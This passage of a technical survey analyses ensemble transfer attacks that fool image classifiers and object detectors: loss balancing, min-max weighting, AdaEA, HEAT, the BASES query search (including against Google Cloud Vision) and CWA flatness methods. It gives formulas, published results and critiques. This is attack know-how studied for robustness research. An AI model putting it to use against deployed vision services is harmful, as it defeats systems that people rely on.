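Each product α_i L_i equals the average loss, so all surrogates start with equal contributions. If YOLOv3's loss is 60 times Faster R-CNN's and the weights are rescaled to sum to one, Faster R-CNN gets a weight of 0.984 and YOLOv3 gets 0.016.

The researchers ran targeted attacks on 500 photographs with these two surrogates and a budget of 10, trying to make a detector report one object as another. Without balancing, the attack succeeded on YOLOv3 91.5% of the time but on Faster R-CNN only 27.9% of the time. Balancing lowered the YOLOv3 rate to 85.7% but raised the Faster R-CNN rate to 71.1%, and it raised the average over five held-out detectors from 9.8% to 27.9%. The two runs differed only in their weights, so the weights explain these changes. Balancing mattered less for segmentation models, which label every pixel, because their losses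 were similar in size.

Balancing equalises the losses without necessarily equalising the gradients. If one model's loss is a multiple of another's, balancing corrects the difference in scale exactly. But a loss can also be large because the model is hard to fool, and then balancing reduces the weight of the model that should get the most.

The two classifiers in the earlier worked example illustrate both cases. In the untargeted attack, model A is confident and has a loss of 0.01, while model B has a loss of 0.69. Balancing gives A 69 times B's weight, which turns B's 50-to-1 advantage under loss fusion into a slight advantage for A. In the targeted attack, A is much further from the target class, with a loss of 4.6 compared with B's 0.69, but balancing favours B by more than 3 to 1.

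### Weights for the worst case

Min-max weighting gives the most weight to the surrogate with the highest attack loss. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, a different group from the one behind the 2026 benchmark, define the attack loss F_k of surrogate k so that it falls as the attack progresses. They then solve

$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{w}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k F_k(\delta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(w_k-\frac{1}{K}\right)^2,$$

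where δ is the perturbation and the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Without the penalty term, the maximum puts all the weight on the surrogate with the highest loss, and the weight jumps whenever another surrogate takes its place. The penalty pulls the weights towards equality. As long as none of them reaches zero, the best weights for a given perturbation are

$$w_k = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{F_k-\bar F}{\gamma},$$

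where F̄ is the average attack loss. A very large γ gives plain averaging.

The algorithm alternates between one gradient step on the perturbation and one small step on the weights. In the main test, γ was 3 and the step size for the weights was 1/50. If the losses stayed constant, each step would close 6% of the remaining gap to the best weights, and the test's 50 steps would close 95% of the initial gap. An ordinary ten-step attack would close less than half of it.

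The test used four small networks trained on MNIST. With equal weights, two of them kept accuracies of 41.1% and 35.0% under attack. Min-max weighting lowered these to 7.4% and 5.8%, while the accuracies of the two networks that were easier to fool rose by 1.4 and 0.3 points. The share of images that fooled all four networks rose from 48.2% to 90.2%. The weight on one of the two harder networks rose from an equal share of 0.25 to 0.45, then fell to 0.3 once the attack began to work on that network.

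Min-max weighting therefore passes both checks as a way to fool a known set of models, but the test doesn't measure transfer because all four networks were surrogates.

The choice of loss may also have made averaging look worse. Wang and colleagues used a margin loss with κ = 50, so the attack keeps optimizing against a fooled model until a wrong class leads by 50 logits. With equal weights, much of the perturbation may go into models that are already fooled. A smaller κ would leave more of it for the harder models, even without adaptive weighting.

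In a test on CIFAR-10, min-max weighting shifted the attack toward the least accurate model in the ensemble, a fully connected network. The other three models were CNNs (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet). The share of images that fooled all four models rose from 70.5% to 81.2% at a perturbation budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fully connected network's accuracy under attack fell from 25.8% to 13.5%, while that of each CNN rose by 1 to 2 points. The fully connected network classified only 55% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 88 to 91% for the CNNs, so an attacker whose target is an unknown but accurate CNN has little reason to prioritize it.

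An example with two surrogates shows how far this can go. Suppose that one direction in pixel space works only against model A and another only against model B. The attacker spends a share s of the budget on A and the rest on B. Let the attack loss be the margin by which the true class leads, so that a model is fooled when its margin is negative:

$$F_A = 2-6s, \qquad F_B = b-4(1-s).$$

Here b is B's margin before the attack. The table compares equal weights with unpenalized min-max weighting, for an ordinary model B (b = 2) and one that is harder to fool (b = 5).

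| Model B | Weighting | Budget spent on A | A's final margin | B's final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Equal | 100% | −4 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Min-max | 40% | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Stubborn | Equal | 100% | −4 | 5 |
| Stubborn | Min-max | 10% | 1.4 | 1.4 |

When B is an ordinary model, min-max weighting is better because it fools both models. When no perturbation within the budget can fool B, min-max weighting still uses 90% of the budget on B and so fools neither model. In that case, if the target resembles A, plain averaging fools it but min-max weighting does not.

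The weights in this example settle at 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so even moderately unequal weights can redirect most of the perturbation. Adding the penalty with γ = 3 would still leave 84% of the budget on B. The attack would fool A only if γ exceeded about 11.7. Real losses are curved and real models share some directions, so the contrast would normally be smaller.

### AdaEA

A high loss shows that a surrogate is hard to fool, but not whether its gradient is useful against other models. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, try to measure that usefulness directly. (They are not the group behind CWA.) At each step, their attack, AdaEA, computes the gradient g_i of every surrogate and takes a trial step along each one. It then records the loss of every surrogate k at every trial image:

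$$s_{k,i} = J_k\left(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\right).$$

The *adversarial ratio* of surrogate i compares the loss its gradient causes on the other surrogates with the loss their own gradients cause:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\beta}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq i}\frac{s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}}.$$

A softmax over these ratios gives the weights:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\rho_i}}{\sum_j e^{\rho_j}}.$$

The constant β, set to 10, determines how strongly the weights respond to differences in the average of s_{k,i}/s_{k,k}. Suppose this average is 0.5 for one of four surrogates and 0.4 for each of the others. The first then gets a weight of 0.48 and the others get about 0.17 each. If the gap were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the first would get 0.87, and if the gap were 0.01, it would get 0.27. The formula can therefore produce anything from nearly equal weights to weights concentrated on one model. The paper's main text gives no actual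 weights.

AdaEA tends to favour surrogates that resemble the rest of the ensemble. In an ensemble of three similar CNNs and one transformer, each CNN's gradient probably works on the other two, which gives that CNN a high ratio. Min-max weighting would give the transformer extra weight if it were the hardest to fool, whereas AdaEA would reduce its weight if its gradient had little effect on the CNNs.

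The second part of AdaEA is a filter for pixels where the surrogates disagree. At each pixel position (p,q), a surrogate's gradient has three entries, one per colour channel. AdaEA treats them as a short vector and computes its average cosine with the corresponding vectors of the other surrogates:

$$d_i^{(p,q)} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq i}\cos\left(g_i^{(p,q)},\,g_k^{(p,q)}\right).$$

Averaging d_i over all surrogates gives the *disparity map* d, whose low values mark disagreement. The filter B is 0 where d is at or below a threshold η, and 1 elsewhere. AdaEA then multiplies the gradient of the weighted ensemble by the filter:

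$$g_{t+1} = \nabla_x J\Big(\sum_k w_k f_k(x_t),\,y\Big)\otimes B,$$

where f_k is the output of surrogate k and ⊗ multiplies entry by entry. Under I-FGSM, a filtered pixel does not move in that step.

With the published threshold of −0.3, the filter is very sensitive to the number of surrogates. The average cosine among K vectors cannot fall below −1/(K−1), which is −0.33 for four surrogates. The filter then removes only pixels where the four directions almost exactly cancel, such as when two point one way and two point the opposite way. With independent gradients, it would remove 37.5% of pixels if the three colour channels always moved together, but only about 3.5% if they varied independently. With five or more surrogates, the average cannot fall below −0.25, so the filter removes nothing unless the attacker changes the threshold.

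Chen and colleagues used two CNNs (ResNet-18 and Inception v3) and two small vision transformers (ViT-Tiny and DeiT-Tiny) as surrogates. The base attack was I-FGSM with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255. The table gives average success rates on eight held-out targets, four CNNs and four transformers.

| Dataset | Plain averaging | SVRE | AdaEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26.6% | 29.4% | 45.1% |
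| CIFAR-100 | 63.8% | 66.2% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet | 46.4% | 46.4% | 49.4% |

AdaEA beat plain averaging by 18.5 points on CIFAR-10 but by only 3.0 on ImageNet, where average success rose by 5.0 points on the transformers and 1.0 on the CNNs. On CIFAR-10, it also beat plain averaging with three other base attacks, by 24.1 points with FGSM, 17.7 with MI-FGSM and 7.9 with DIM. The comparison with SVRE is less reliable, because the paper lists four inner steps for SVRE, whereas Xiong and colleagues used sixteen for an ensemble of four models.

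An ablation on CIFAR-10 added the weights and the filter separately:

| Attack | CNN targets | Transformer targets | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 30.0% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Adaptive weights only | 39.5% | 40.2% | 39.8% |
| Filter only | 38.3% | 47.6% | 42.4% |
| Both | 40.9% | 49.7% | 44.8% |

The adaptive weights pass the second check here, since they add 12.5 points on their own. But they add only 2.4 points for an attacker who already uses the filter. (The paper reports a total gain of 22.4 points, but its own figures give 17.5.) The ablation also used the dataset with by far the largest gain, so it provides little evidence that the weights matter on ImageNet.

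In a separate test with only ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny as surrogates, raising β increased success on transformers and reduced it on CNNs. The weights evidently shifted towards the transformer, so giving it a fixed, larger weight might have worked just as well. AdaEA's gain was much smaller when all the surrogates came from one family. With three transformers as surrogates, AdaEA changed success on CNNs from 36.7% to 36.5% and on transformers from 69.8% to 72.7%. With two CNNs and two transformers, it raised success on CNNs from 31.6% to 42.9% and on transformers from 24.4% to 51.0%.

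### HEAT

*Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* introduces HEAT, which first looks for a direction the surrogates share and then computes two sets of weights. It finds this direction with the singular value decomposition of the stacked gradients, G = UΣVᵀ. The columns v_i of V are mutually orthogonal directions in pixel space, and the singular value σ_i measures how much of the gradients lies along v_i. HEAT keeps the smallest number k of directions whose singular values make up at least 70% of the total, and adds them up:

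$$V_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i v_i.$$

It then moves the image one step along the sign of V_k and computes fresh gradients there.

If v_i is a singular vector, so is −v_i, and the published algorithm doesn't specify how to choose the one that raises the losses. When no direction stands out, as with four orthogonal gradients of equal length, the three directions HEAT keeps are arbitrary. A poor choice doesn't necessarily ruin the attack, because the final update follows the fresh gradients rather than V_k.

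The first set of weights, called intra-domain coherence, resembles AdaEA's adversarial ratio. It also uses the losses s_{k,i} that the surrogates have after trial steps, but takes the logarithm of the numerator:

$$w_i^{\text{intra}} \propto \sum_{k\neq i}\frac{\log s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}}.$$

HEAT divides these sums by their total instead of applying a softmax. As printed, the formula reverses the ranking when the losses are below 1, because the logarithms are then negative and so is their total. A loss is below 1 whenever the surrogate gives the true class a probability above 0.37. For example, suppose there are two surrogates, and A's step raises B's loss to 0.5 while B's step raises A's loss only to 0.1. A's gradient transfers better but gets a weight of 0.23, while B's gets 0.77.

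The second set, inter-domain divergence, combines a surrogate's loss at the intermediate image with the reciprocal of its gradient's average cosine with the others. HEAT turns each quantity into a share, S for the loss and A for the alignment. At a temperature of 1, a setting that controls how sharply the shares differ, the shares sum to one over the surrogates. The weight is the reciprocal of an entropy:

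$$w_i^{\text{inter}} \propto \frac{1}{-S_i\log S_i - A_i\log A_i}.$$

The paper's explanation doesn't match these formulas. According to the paper, surrogates with better aligned gradients get larger alignment factors, but the reciprocal makes those factors smaller. Large contributions are also supposed to produce low entropy, but −S log S is small when S is near either zero or one. A surrogate with both shares at 0.1 gets 1.6 times the weight of one with both at 0.4. These may be misprints that aren't in the code, but they make it hard to know which surrogates get the most weight in HEAT in practice.

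HEAT multiplies the two weights for each surrogate and uses the products to combine the fresh gradients. Its experiments used the same four surrogates and eight targets as AdaEA's, with a budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | Plain averaging | SVRE | AdaEA | HEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.0% | 23.8% | 32.3% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.7% | 61.6% |
| ImageNet | 18.4% | 25.7% | 38.3% | 44.1% |

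HEAT has the highest average on every dataset, but the baselines are weak. Plain averaging reached 46.4% on ImageNet in AdaEA's experiments, more than HEAT reached in its own. HEAT's lead was also smaller with MI-FGSM on CIFAR-10, where it reached 63.1%, against 60.5% for SVRE and 59.7% for AdaEA. In the CIFAR-10 comparison with I-FGSM, all eight of SVRE's success rates match those in the AdaEA paper to the second decimal, although the two papers list different step counts, so these results may not come from a new run.

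In the ablation, also on CIFAR-10, plain averaging reached 13.0% on the held-out targets. Adding the shared direction raised this to 31.7%, then the coherence weights raised it to 36.7% and the divergence weights to 40.3%. The shared direction thus adds 18.8 points and the two sets of weights add 8.6. The paper does not report the weight values, so the first check remains unresolved for HEAT too.

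The gain from the shared direction may come from moving to an intermediate image before computing the final gradients, rather than from the singular vectors. SVRE also makes such a move in its inner loop. The ablation does not include a version that takes the intermediate step along the plain average gradient, so it does not isolate the effect of the decomposition.

### Searching the weights with queries

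AdaEA and HEAT use only the surrogates to predict what will work on an unseen model. (So does SMER, by Tang et al., which learns its weights by reinforcement learning.) An attacker who can query the target can test the prediction instead. Surrogate ensemble search, or BASES, by Cai and colleagues, does this by searching over the weights instead of the pixels. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 pixel values, but an ensemble of 20 surrogates has only 20 weights. For a targeted attack, the search works as follows:

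1. Give all N surrogates a weight of 1/N, craft a perturbation, and send the image to the target. Stop if it returns the target class.
2. Otherwise, choose one surrogate and make two new sets of weights, one with its weight raised by a fixed amount and one with it lowered. Rescale both sets to sum to one.
3. Craft a perturbation with each set and query the target with both images.
4. Stop if either succeeds. If not, keep the set that gives the target model the lower attack loss, and go on to another surrogate.

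Each change of weight takes two queries, and the search needs the target's scores as well as its label. The table gives published results for targeted attacks with a perturbation budget of 16. The two competing attacks also use surrogates. TREMBA searches the inputs of a trained perturbation generator, and GFCS tries the surrogates' gradient directions on the target. BASES was limited to 50 queries per image, and the other two were limited to 500.

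| Attack | Dimensions searched | VGG-19: success, average queries | DenseNet-121: success, average queries | ResNeXt-50: success, average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASES | 20 | 95.9%, 3.0 | 99.4%, 1.8 | 99.7%, 1.8 |
| GFCS | 1,000 | 89.1%, 101 | 95.2%, 76 | 92.9%, 86 |
| TREMBA | 1,568 | 89.2%, 92 | 90.5%, 70 | 85.1%, 100 |

For untargeted attacks, BASES needed 1.2 queries on average and succeeded in at least 99.8% of cases.

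BASES queries the target model, so its final success rates can't be compared with those of attacks that get a single try. *BlackboxBench* also describes the weights in BASES as depending on feedback from the target. Only the first query, which uses equal weights, is a pure transfer attack. With VGG-19 as the target, that query succeeded on 54% of 100 images, and the success rate rose to 96% with 50 queries. The average number of queries is therefore low largely because equal weights worked on the first query for many images.

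Some of the rise from 54% to 96% would occur even if the attacker chose the weights at random, because the attacker can test up to 50 different perturbations instead of one and needs only one to succeed. Fifty queries allow 24 changes of weight, little more than one for each of the 20 surrogates.

Another experiment by Cai and colleagues suggests that variety alone accounts for much of the gain. They ran the search against VGG-19, saved the sequence of perturbations, and tried them in order on six other models, using only the label each model returned. Although the weights had been adapted to VGG-19 rather than to these models, the sequence fooled five of the six in almost every case. On the sixth, the large vision transformer ViT-L-16, success rose from 18% with the first perturbation to 63% with the whole sequence. A comparison with random weights at the same number of queries would show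 how much the target's feedback adds.

Changing one weight at a time doesn't seem to weaken the search much. The results were about the same when the researchers gave the attack full access to the target and computed the exact gradient of its loss with respect to the weights.

The work on object detectors combined this search with loss balancing. With at most five queries and a budget of 10, average success on the five held-out detectors was 24.2% with the search alone, 27.9% with balancing alone and 48.7% with both. The search alone also raised success on Faster R-CNN, one of the surrogates, from 27.9% to 61.4%, so it may have partly corrected the same imbalance in losses. The search also helped on segmentation models, whose losses were already similar, so balancing can't explain that gain. With four surrogates and 20 queries, the share of pixels given the target label rose from 26% to 64%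 on one held-out network and from 17% to 64% on another. These results also don't separate the effect of better weights from that of more attempts.

Cai and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose models and full set of labels they didn't know. With a perturbation budget of 12, they changed the top label for 91 of 100 images, using 2.9 queries per image on average. Any change of top label counted as a success, which is much easier than forcing a chosen class. The main burden was the attacker's own computation, since crafting one perturbation with 20 surrogates took about 18 seconds on a graphics card of the time. An image that used all 50 queries would have taken about 15 minutes.

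## Common weaknesses: flat regions near every model's optimum

The weighting methods change how much each surrogate counts, but do little to specify what kind of image the attack should look for. Chen and colleagues address this with the Common Weakness Attack (CWA), which searches for an image close to a local optimum of every surrogate, in a region where the losses change slowly. They call such an image a *common weakness*.

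### Curvature and distance

Let F_i be the attack loss of model i, which for an untargeted attack is the logarithm of the true class's probability. Let p_i be the local minimum of F_i nearest to the image x. Near p_i, a second-order expansion gives

$$F_i(x) \approx F_i(p_i) + \tfrac12 (x-p_i)^{\top} H_i\,(x-p_i),$$

where H_i is the *Hessian* at p_i, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. There is no first-order term because the slope at a minimum is zero.

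The attacker wants this to be low on average over all classifiers, including the target. Chen and colleagues set aside the first term, arguing that local optima are about as good as the global one. The second term depends on both curvature and distance, and they bound it by a product of two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x-p_i)^{\top}H_i(x-p_i)\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[\|H_i\|_F\right]\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\|x-p_i\|_2^2\right].$$

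The Frobenius norm ‖H‖_F is the square root of the sum of H's squared entries. The attacker can lower the bound by reducing either factor.

The split requires curvature and squared distance to be uncorrelated across models, though the paper states this assumption for the distance itself. If one model has curvature 1 and squared distance 1, and another has 9 for both, the average product is 41 but the product of the averages is 25, so the bound fails. If the sharper model is instead the nearer one, the average product is 9 and the bound holds. An ensemble attack tends towards this second case on its surrogates, because the minimum of a sum of parabolas lies closer to the sharper one's optimum, but this isn't guaranteed to hold for unseen models.

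The other premises are weaker. The theorems cited for the quality of local optima concern a network's parameters during training, not the pixels of an image. The expansion also assumes bowl-shaped minima. In a network with ReLU activations, such as a ResNet, the logits are linear in the pixels within each of many small regions. Inside such a region, the logarithm of the true class's probability can only be straight or curve downwards, so it has no bowl-shaped minimum. Its minima lie on the boundaries between regions, where the Hessian doesn't exist, or at the edge of the perturbation budget, where the slope need not be zero. The derivation therefore works better as a motivation for the attack than as a description of the actual losses.

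### Two parabolas

A one-dimensional example shows the effect of the two factors. Surrogates A and B have attack losses ½h(x − p_A)² and ½h(x − p_B)², and a model is fooled when its loss is below 1. The image is at x = 0, halfway between the two optima. An unseen model has the same curvature h and its optimum at 1.5.

| Curvature h | Optima of A and B | Loss of A and of B at the midpoint | Loss of the unseen model |
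|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (sharp) | −1 and 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 8 (sharp) | −0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 9 |
| 0.5 (flat) | −1 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 (flat) | −0.25 and 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

If two surrogates have sharp optima that are far apart, an image between those optima fools neither model. An attack on the average loss stalls there because the two gradients cancel, even if the losses share a flat basin elsewhere within the perturbation budget. In such a basin, the image midway between the two optima fools both surrogates and the unseen model.

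Bringing the surrogates' optima closer together helps against an unseen model only if that model's optimum moves closer too. Chen and colleagues argue that it usually will. They treat the models' optima as draws from one normal distribution, so a small spread among the surrogates suggests a small spread among the targets. With six surrogates, one region's squared spread would have to be about five times another's for their statistical test to support that conclusion at the 5% level.

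### The sharpness-aware step

The first part of CWA adapts *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), a method for training networks. It steps backwards, in the direction that weakens the attack, and then computes the forward step from the worse position:

$$x^{r} = \mathrm{Clip}\left\{x_t + r\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla F(x_t)\right\}, \qquad x^{f} = \mathrm{Clip}\left\{x^{r} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla F(x^{r})\right\}.$$

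F is the attack loss of the averaged logits. On the 0–255 scale, r is about 1.1 and α is 3.2. A pixel's value moves by 2.1 in total if its gradient has the same sign at both points, and by 4.3, following the second gradient, if the sign flips. The step therefore gives extra weight to pixels where the slope is unstable.

The quantity SAM tries to reduce is the rise in loss after the backward step δ, which is approximately

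$$F(x+\delta)-F(x) \approx r\,\|\nabla F(x)\|_1 + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta .$$

The derivation requires low curvature, but the first term in the rise in loss is the slope. The rise mainly measures curvature only near an optimum, where the slope is almost zero.

### The cosine similarity encourager

The second part, the *cosine similarity encourager* (CSE), updates the image with one surrogate after another. Two surrogates and a small step β are enough to show why this rewards agreement. The attack first moves the image by −βg₁. The second surrogate's gradient at the new position is approximately g₂ − βH₂g₁, so the two steps together move the image by

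$$-\beta(g_1+g_2)+\beta^2 H_2 g_1 .$$

With the surrogates in the opposite order, the last term is β²H₁g₂. Averaged over both orders, the movement is

$$-\beta(g_1+g_2)+\frac{\beta^2}{2}\left(H_2g_1+H_1g_2\right) = -\beta(g_1+g_2)+\frac{\beta^2}{2}\nabla_x(g_1\cdot g_2).$$

The first part of the update matches plain averaging. The second pushes the image towards places where the two surrogates' gradients have a higher dot product. A parallel attack lacks this second part because it computes both gradients at the same image. The argument assumes that the surrogates are used in random order, but the published algorithm uses a fixed order.

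CSE also divides each gradient by its length, which turns the dot product into a cosine. Chen and colleagues added this step because gradients of very different lengths made the method incompatible with SAM.

To connect agreeing gradients with nearby optima, they prove that

$$\frac1n\sum_i\|x-p_i\|_2^2 \le -\frac{2M}{n}\sum_{j<i} g_i\cdot g_j,$$

where M depends on the inverse Hessians. The proof assumes that x is already the optimum of the ensemble, where the gradients sum to zero. With two surrogates, g₂ is then −g₁ and their dot product is −‖g₁‖². Raising it means shortening both gradients, which does bring the image closer to each optimum. But the cosine is −1 however short the gradients are, so it reveals nothing about the distance. Away from the ensemble optimum, the inequality breaks down: if the gradients agreed, it would require a negative squared distance. The theorem thus supports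 a dot product at one special point, while the attack encourages a cosine everywhere.

### The combined attack

CWA keeps SAM's backward step and replaces its forward step with CSE. Each iteration of the version with momentum, MI-CWA, works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the averaged logits and take the backward step of size r.
2. From there, go through the surrogates one at a time. Divide each surrogate's gradient by its length, add it to an inner momentum, and move the image by β times that momentum.
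3. Add the total displacement from x_t to the outer momentum, return to x_t, and move by α in the direction of the momentum's sign.

This takes two gradients per surrogate and iteration, twice as many as MI-FGSM.

The expansion behind CSE assumes that the inner step size β approaches zero, but Chen and colleagues set it to 50, which is far too large for that assumption. A vector of length 1 spread over 150,528 pixel values has a typical entry of 1/388, so one inner step would move a typical pixel value by about 33 on the 0–255 scale, twice the budget of 16. Clipping then cuts many of these changes back to the limit. In their ablation, success rose with β and then levelled off or fell, so large steps do help, though perhaps for reasons other than the one in the derivation.

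### Results with and without robust surrogates

The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten iterations. The six surrogates were four normally trained ResNets and two adversarially trained models (a ResNet-50 and the small transformer XCiT-S12). The 31 targets were 16 normally trained models, 8 adversarially trained models and 7 other defences.

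An ablation without outer momentum tests the two parts of CWA separately. The table shows the ablation's published success rates, averaged by target type, with MI-FGSM for comparison.

| Attack | 16 normally trained targets | 8 adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 69.8% | 29.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 82.1% | 37.2% |
| SAM only | 84.1% | 36.5% |
| CSE only | 89.7% | 73.6% |
| CWA | 85.2% | 76.5% |

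Nearly all the gain on adversarially trained targets comes from CSE. Adding the flatness step to CSE gains another 2.9 points on those targets but loses 4.5 points on normally trained ones. SAM alone does about as well as momentum, which needs half as many gradients.

At a budget of 4/255, the momentum versions of SAM and CWA performed about equally well on the normally trained targets (59.2% and 59.1%, compared with 52.4% for MI-FGSM). The paper reports an advantage of about five points for its methods on the adversarially trained targets.

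The adversarially trained targets were fairly similar to the surrogates. They included another ResNet-50 and two larger XCiT models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this similarity and use it to explain the gain. They argue that when only one surrogate resembles the target, the other surrogates overwhelm that surrogate's gradient in a plain average, and that CWA prevents this.

They also repeated the experiment with only the four normally trained ResNets. Average success on the adversarially trained targets was then 34.8% for MI-FGSM and about 37% for MI-CWA, so the gain of some 40 points had shrunk to about 2. Four older networks, three Inception models and a ResNet-152, gave much the same result. On transformers, CWA was worse than the plain attack:

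| Target (surrogates: four ResNets) | MI-FGSM | MI-SAM | MI-CWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 52.9% | 61.9% | 46.6% |
| Swin-S | 60.3% | 70.8% | 58.2% |
| MaxViT-T | 61.6% | 70.5% | 54.5% |

With closely related surrogates, drawing the image towards their shared optima may have made it overfit their family, while the flatness step still helped. (CWA also scores poorly in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues.)

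The large gain with robust surrogates may have a simpler explanation. Adversarial training usually makes a network less confident and its loss smoother, so its input gradient is probably much shorter than an ordinary ResNet's. Under logit fusion, which the baselines used, the two robust surrogates would then have had little influence. CSE gives every surrogate's gradient the same length, which corrects this imbalance whether or not there is a common weakness. The paper doesn't include a parallel average of normalised gradients, which would have distinguished between the two explanations.

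A test on object detectors fits the same explanation. The researchers used YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 to train a single printed-style patch that could be pasted into any picture. Across six held-out detectors, average precision (lower means a stronger attack) was 37.4% with averaged losses and 12.4% with CWA. The patch from averaged losses looked much like one trained on YOLOv5 alone, and the researchers suspect that it relied almost entirely on that model.

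The comparison with SVRE also needs a caveat, because the paper's gradient count implies one inner-loop step per surrogate, whereas Xiong and colleagues used four. Extra computation does not explain CWA's lead over MI-FGSM, since CWA did better across the 31 targets even with five iterations to MI-FGSM's ten.

### Does flatness cause transfer?

As direct evidence, Chen and colleagues plotted the losses of robust target models around adversarial examples. The curves were flatter around the MI-CWA example than around the MI-FGSM one, and the models' optima were closer together. The average cosine between surrogate and target gradients also rose from 0.024 to 0.032, and the average among surrogates rose from 0.185 to 0.193. Both increases are small compared with the gain of 40 points. If the average among surrogates includes each surrogate's cosine of 1 with itself, the values for distinct surrogates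 are only about 0.02 and 0.03.

The plots also can't show which came first. Flatness may simply follow from success, because the loss curves least when a model is confident, whether it is right or wrong. For a two-class model, the slope and curvature of the attack loss with respect to the margin are:

| Probability of the true class | Size of the slope | Size of the curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (not fooled) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
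| 0.5 (at the boundary) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 (thoroughly fooled) | 0.99 | 0.01 |

An attack that fools the target thoroughly therefore ends in a region of low curvature even if it wasn't designed to find one. Its final image is as flat as the original when measured by curvature, but has the steepest slope of the three images. *LGV* (2022) points out that a surface with no gradient would be the flattest possible and would stop any gradient-based attack.

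*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* argues that some measures of flatness mislead the attacker. It distinguishes two of them within a radius ξ of the adversarial image:

$$\Psi_0(x) = \max_{x'}\left(F(x')-F(x)\right), \qquad \Psi_1(x) = \xi\,\max_{x'}\|\nabla F(x')\|_2 .$$

*Zeroth-order flatness*, Ψ₀, is the largest rise in loss nearby, and *first-order flatness*, Ψ₁, is based on the steepest slope nearby. If the radius is too small, an attack that minimises Ψ₀ can settle in a poor region that only looks flat. The paper claims that minimising Ψ₁ can also mislead an attack, by leading it to a flat patch surrounded by steep slopes, which the paper calls *deceptive flatness*. However, if both measures cover the same Euclidean radius, Ψ₁ can't be smaller than Ψ₀, because the loss can't rise by more than the steepest slope times the distance. A steep slope inside the radius also raises Ψ₁ directly. Such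 a patch can therefore mislead the attack only if the steep slopes lie outside the radius or the attack's samples miss them.

The paper's remedy, the Adversarial Flatness Attack (AFA), combines both measures. It estimates them from gradients g₀ to g₃ at four neighbouring points and follows

$$g_0+g_1+g_2+g_3+\lambda\left[\beta_f(g_1-g_0)+(1-\beta_f)(g_3-g_2)\right].$$

The flatness terms in the bracket change the weight of each gradient by about 0.16% with the stated settings (β_f = 0.5 and λ = 0.0031). In effect, AFA averages gradients at four points and repeats this for 20 random samples around the image. Removing the added g₁, g₂ and g₃ while keeping the flatness terms made the attack much weaker.

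Their other results also point to the sampling. The table shows untargeted success with Inception v3 as the only surrogate and a budget of 16/255. The RAP attack lowers the worst nearby loss, and PGN, from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), penalises the slope.

| Attack | Flatness measure | Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training | Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial training | ViT-B/16 |
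|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | Zeroth-order | 17.0% | 8.3% | 23.7% |
| MI-FGSM with 20 random samples | None | 62.1% | 43.2% | 46.0% |
| PGN | First-order | 64.4% | 46.2% | 50.7% |
| AFA | Both | 73.0% | 50.9% | 56.7% |

Plain sampling, without a flatness penalty, came within five points of PGN and far outperformed RAP. AFA did better than plain sampling but used four times as many gradients, and the paper doesn't compare the two with the same number of gradients.

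Flatness may still play a role. Averaging gradients over random neighbours approximates the gradient of the average loss around the image, and that average is low only if the loss is low across much of the neighbourhood. If flatness helps, the useful kind may be a low average loss over a wide region rather than the absence of one steep direction. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) gives this some support. It reports a very strong correlation between flatness and transfer across attacks, and the correlation is stronger when flatness is measured by the standard deviation of the loss in a region than by the slope. All the adversarial examples fooled their surrogates, so the correlation isn't just a difference between attacks that succeeded on the surrogate and attacks that failed. But the attacks differed in more than flatness,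 so the correlation doesn't establish that flatness improves transfer.

The theory was slow to follow. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* lists the missing theoretical link between flatness and transfer as its main limitation. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, supply a bound on the expected attack loss over the target population, R_T:

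$$R_T(x) \le \hat R_S(x) + \underbrace{\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\hat R_S(x+\delta)-\hat R_S(x)}_{\text{sharpness}} + \frac{1}{c_1}D + c_2 r + \varepsilon_K ,$$

where R̂_S is the average attack loss on the surrogates, scaled so that it can't be negative. D measures how differently the surrogate and target populations respond to images that already fool the surrogates. The constant r here is a cap on the surrogate loss, and ε_K corrects for having only K surrogates.

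An upper bound can't show that flatness causes transfer, and this one is loose. If the neighbourhood's radius ρ equals the pixel budget, ε_K is about 72 for six surrogates, although the loss can't exceed 1. A larger ρ reduces ε_K but increases the sharpness term, because the neighbourhood eventually includes the original image, on which the attack fails.

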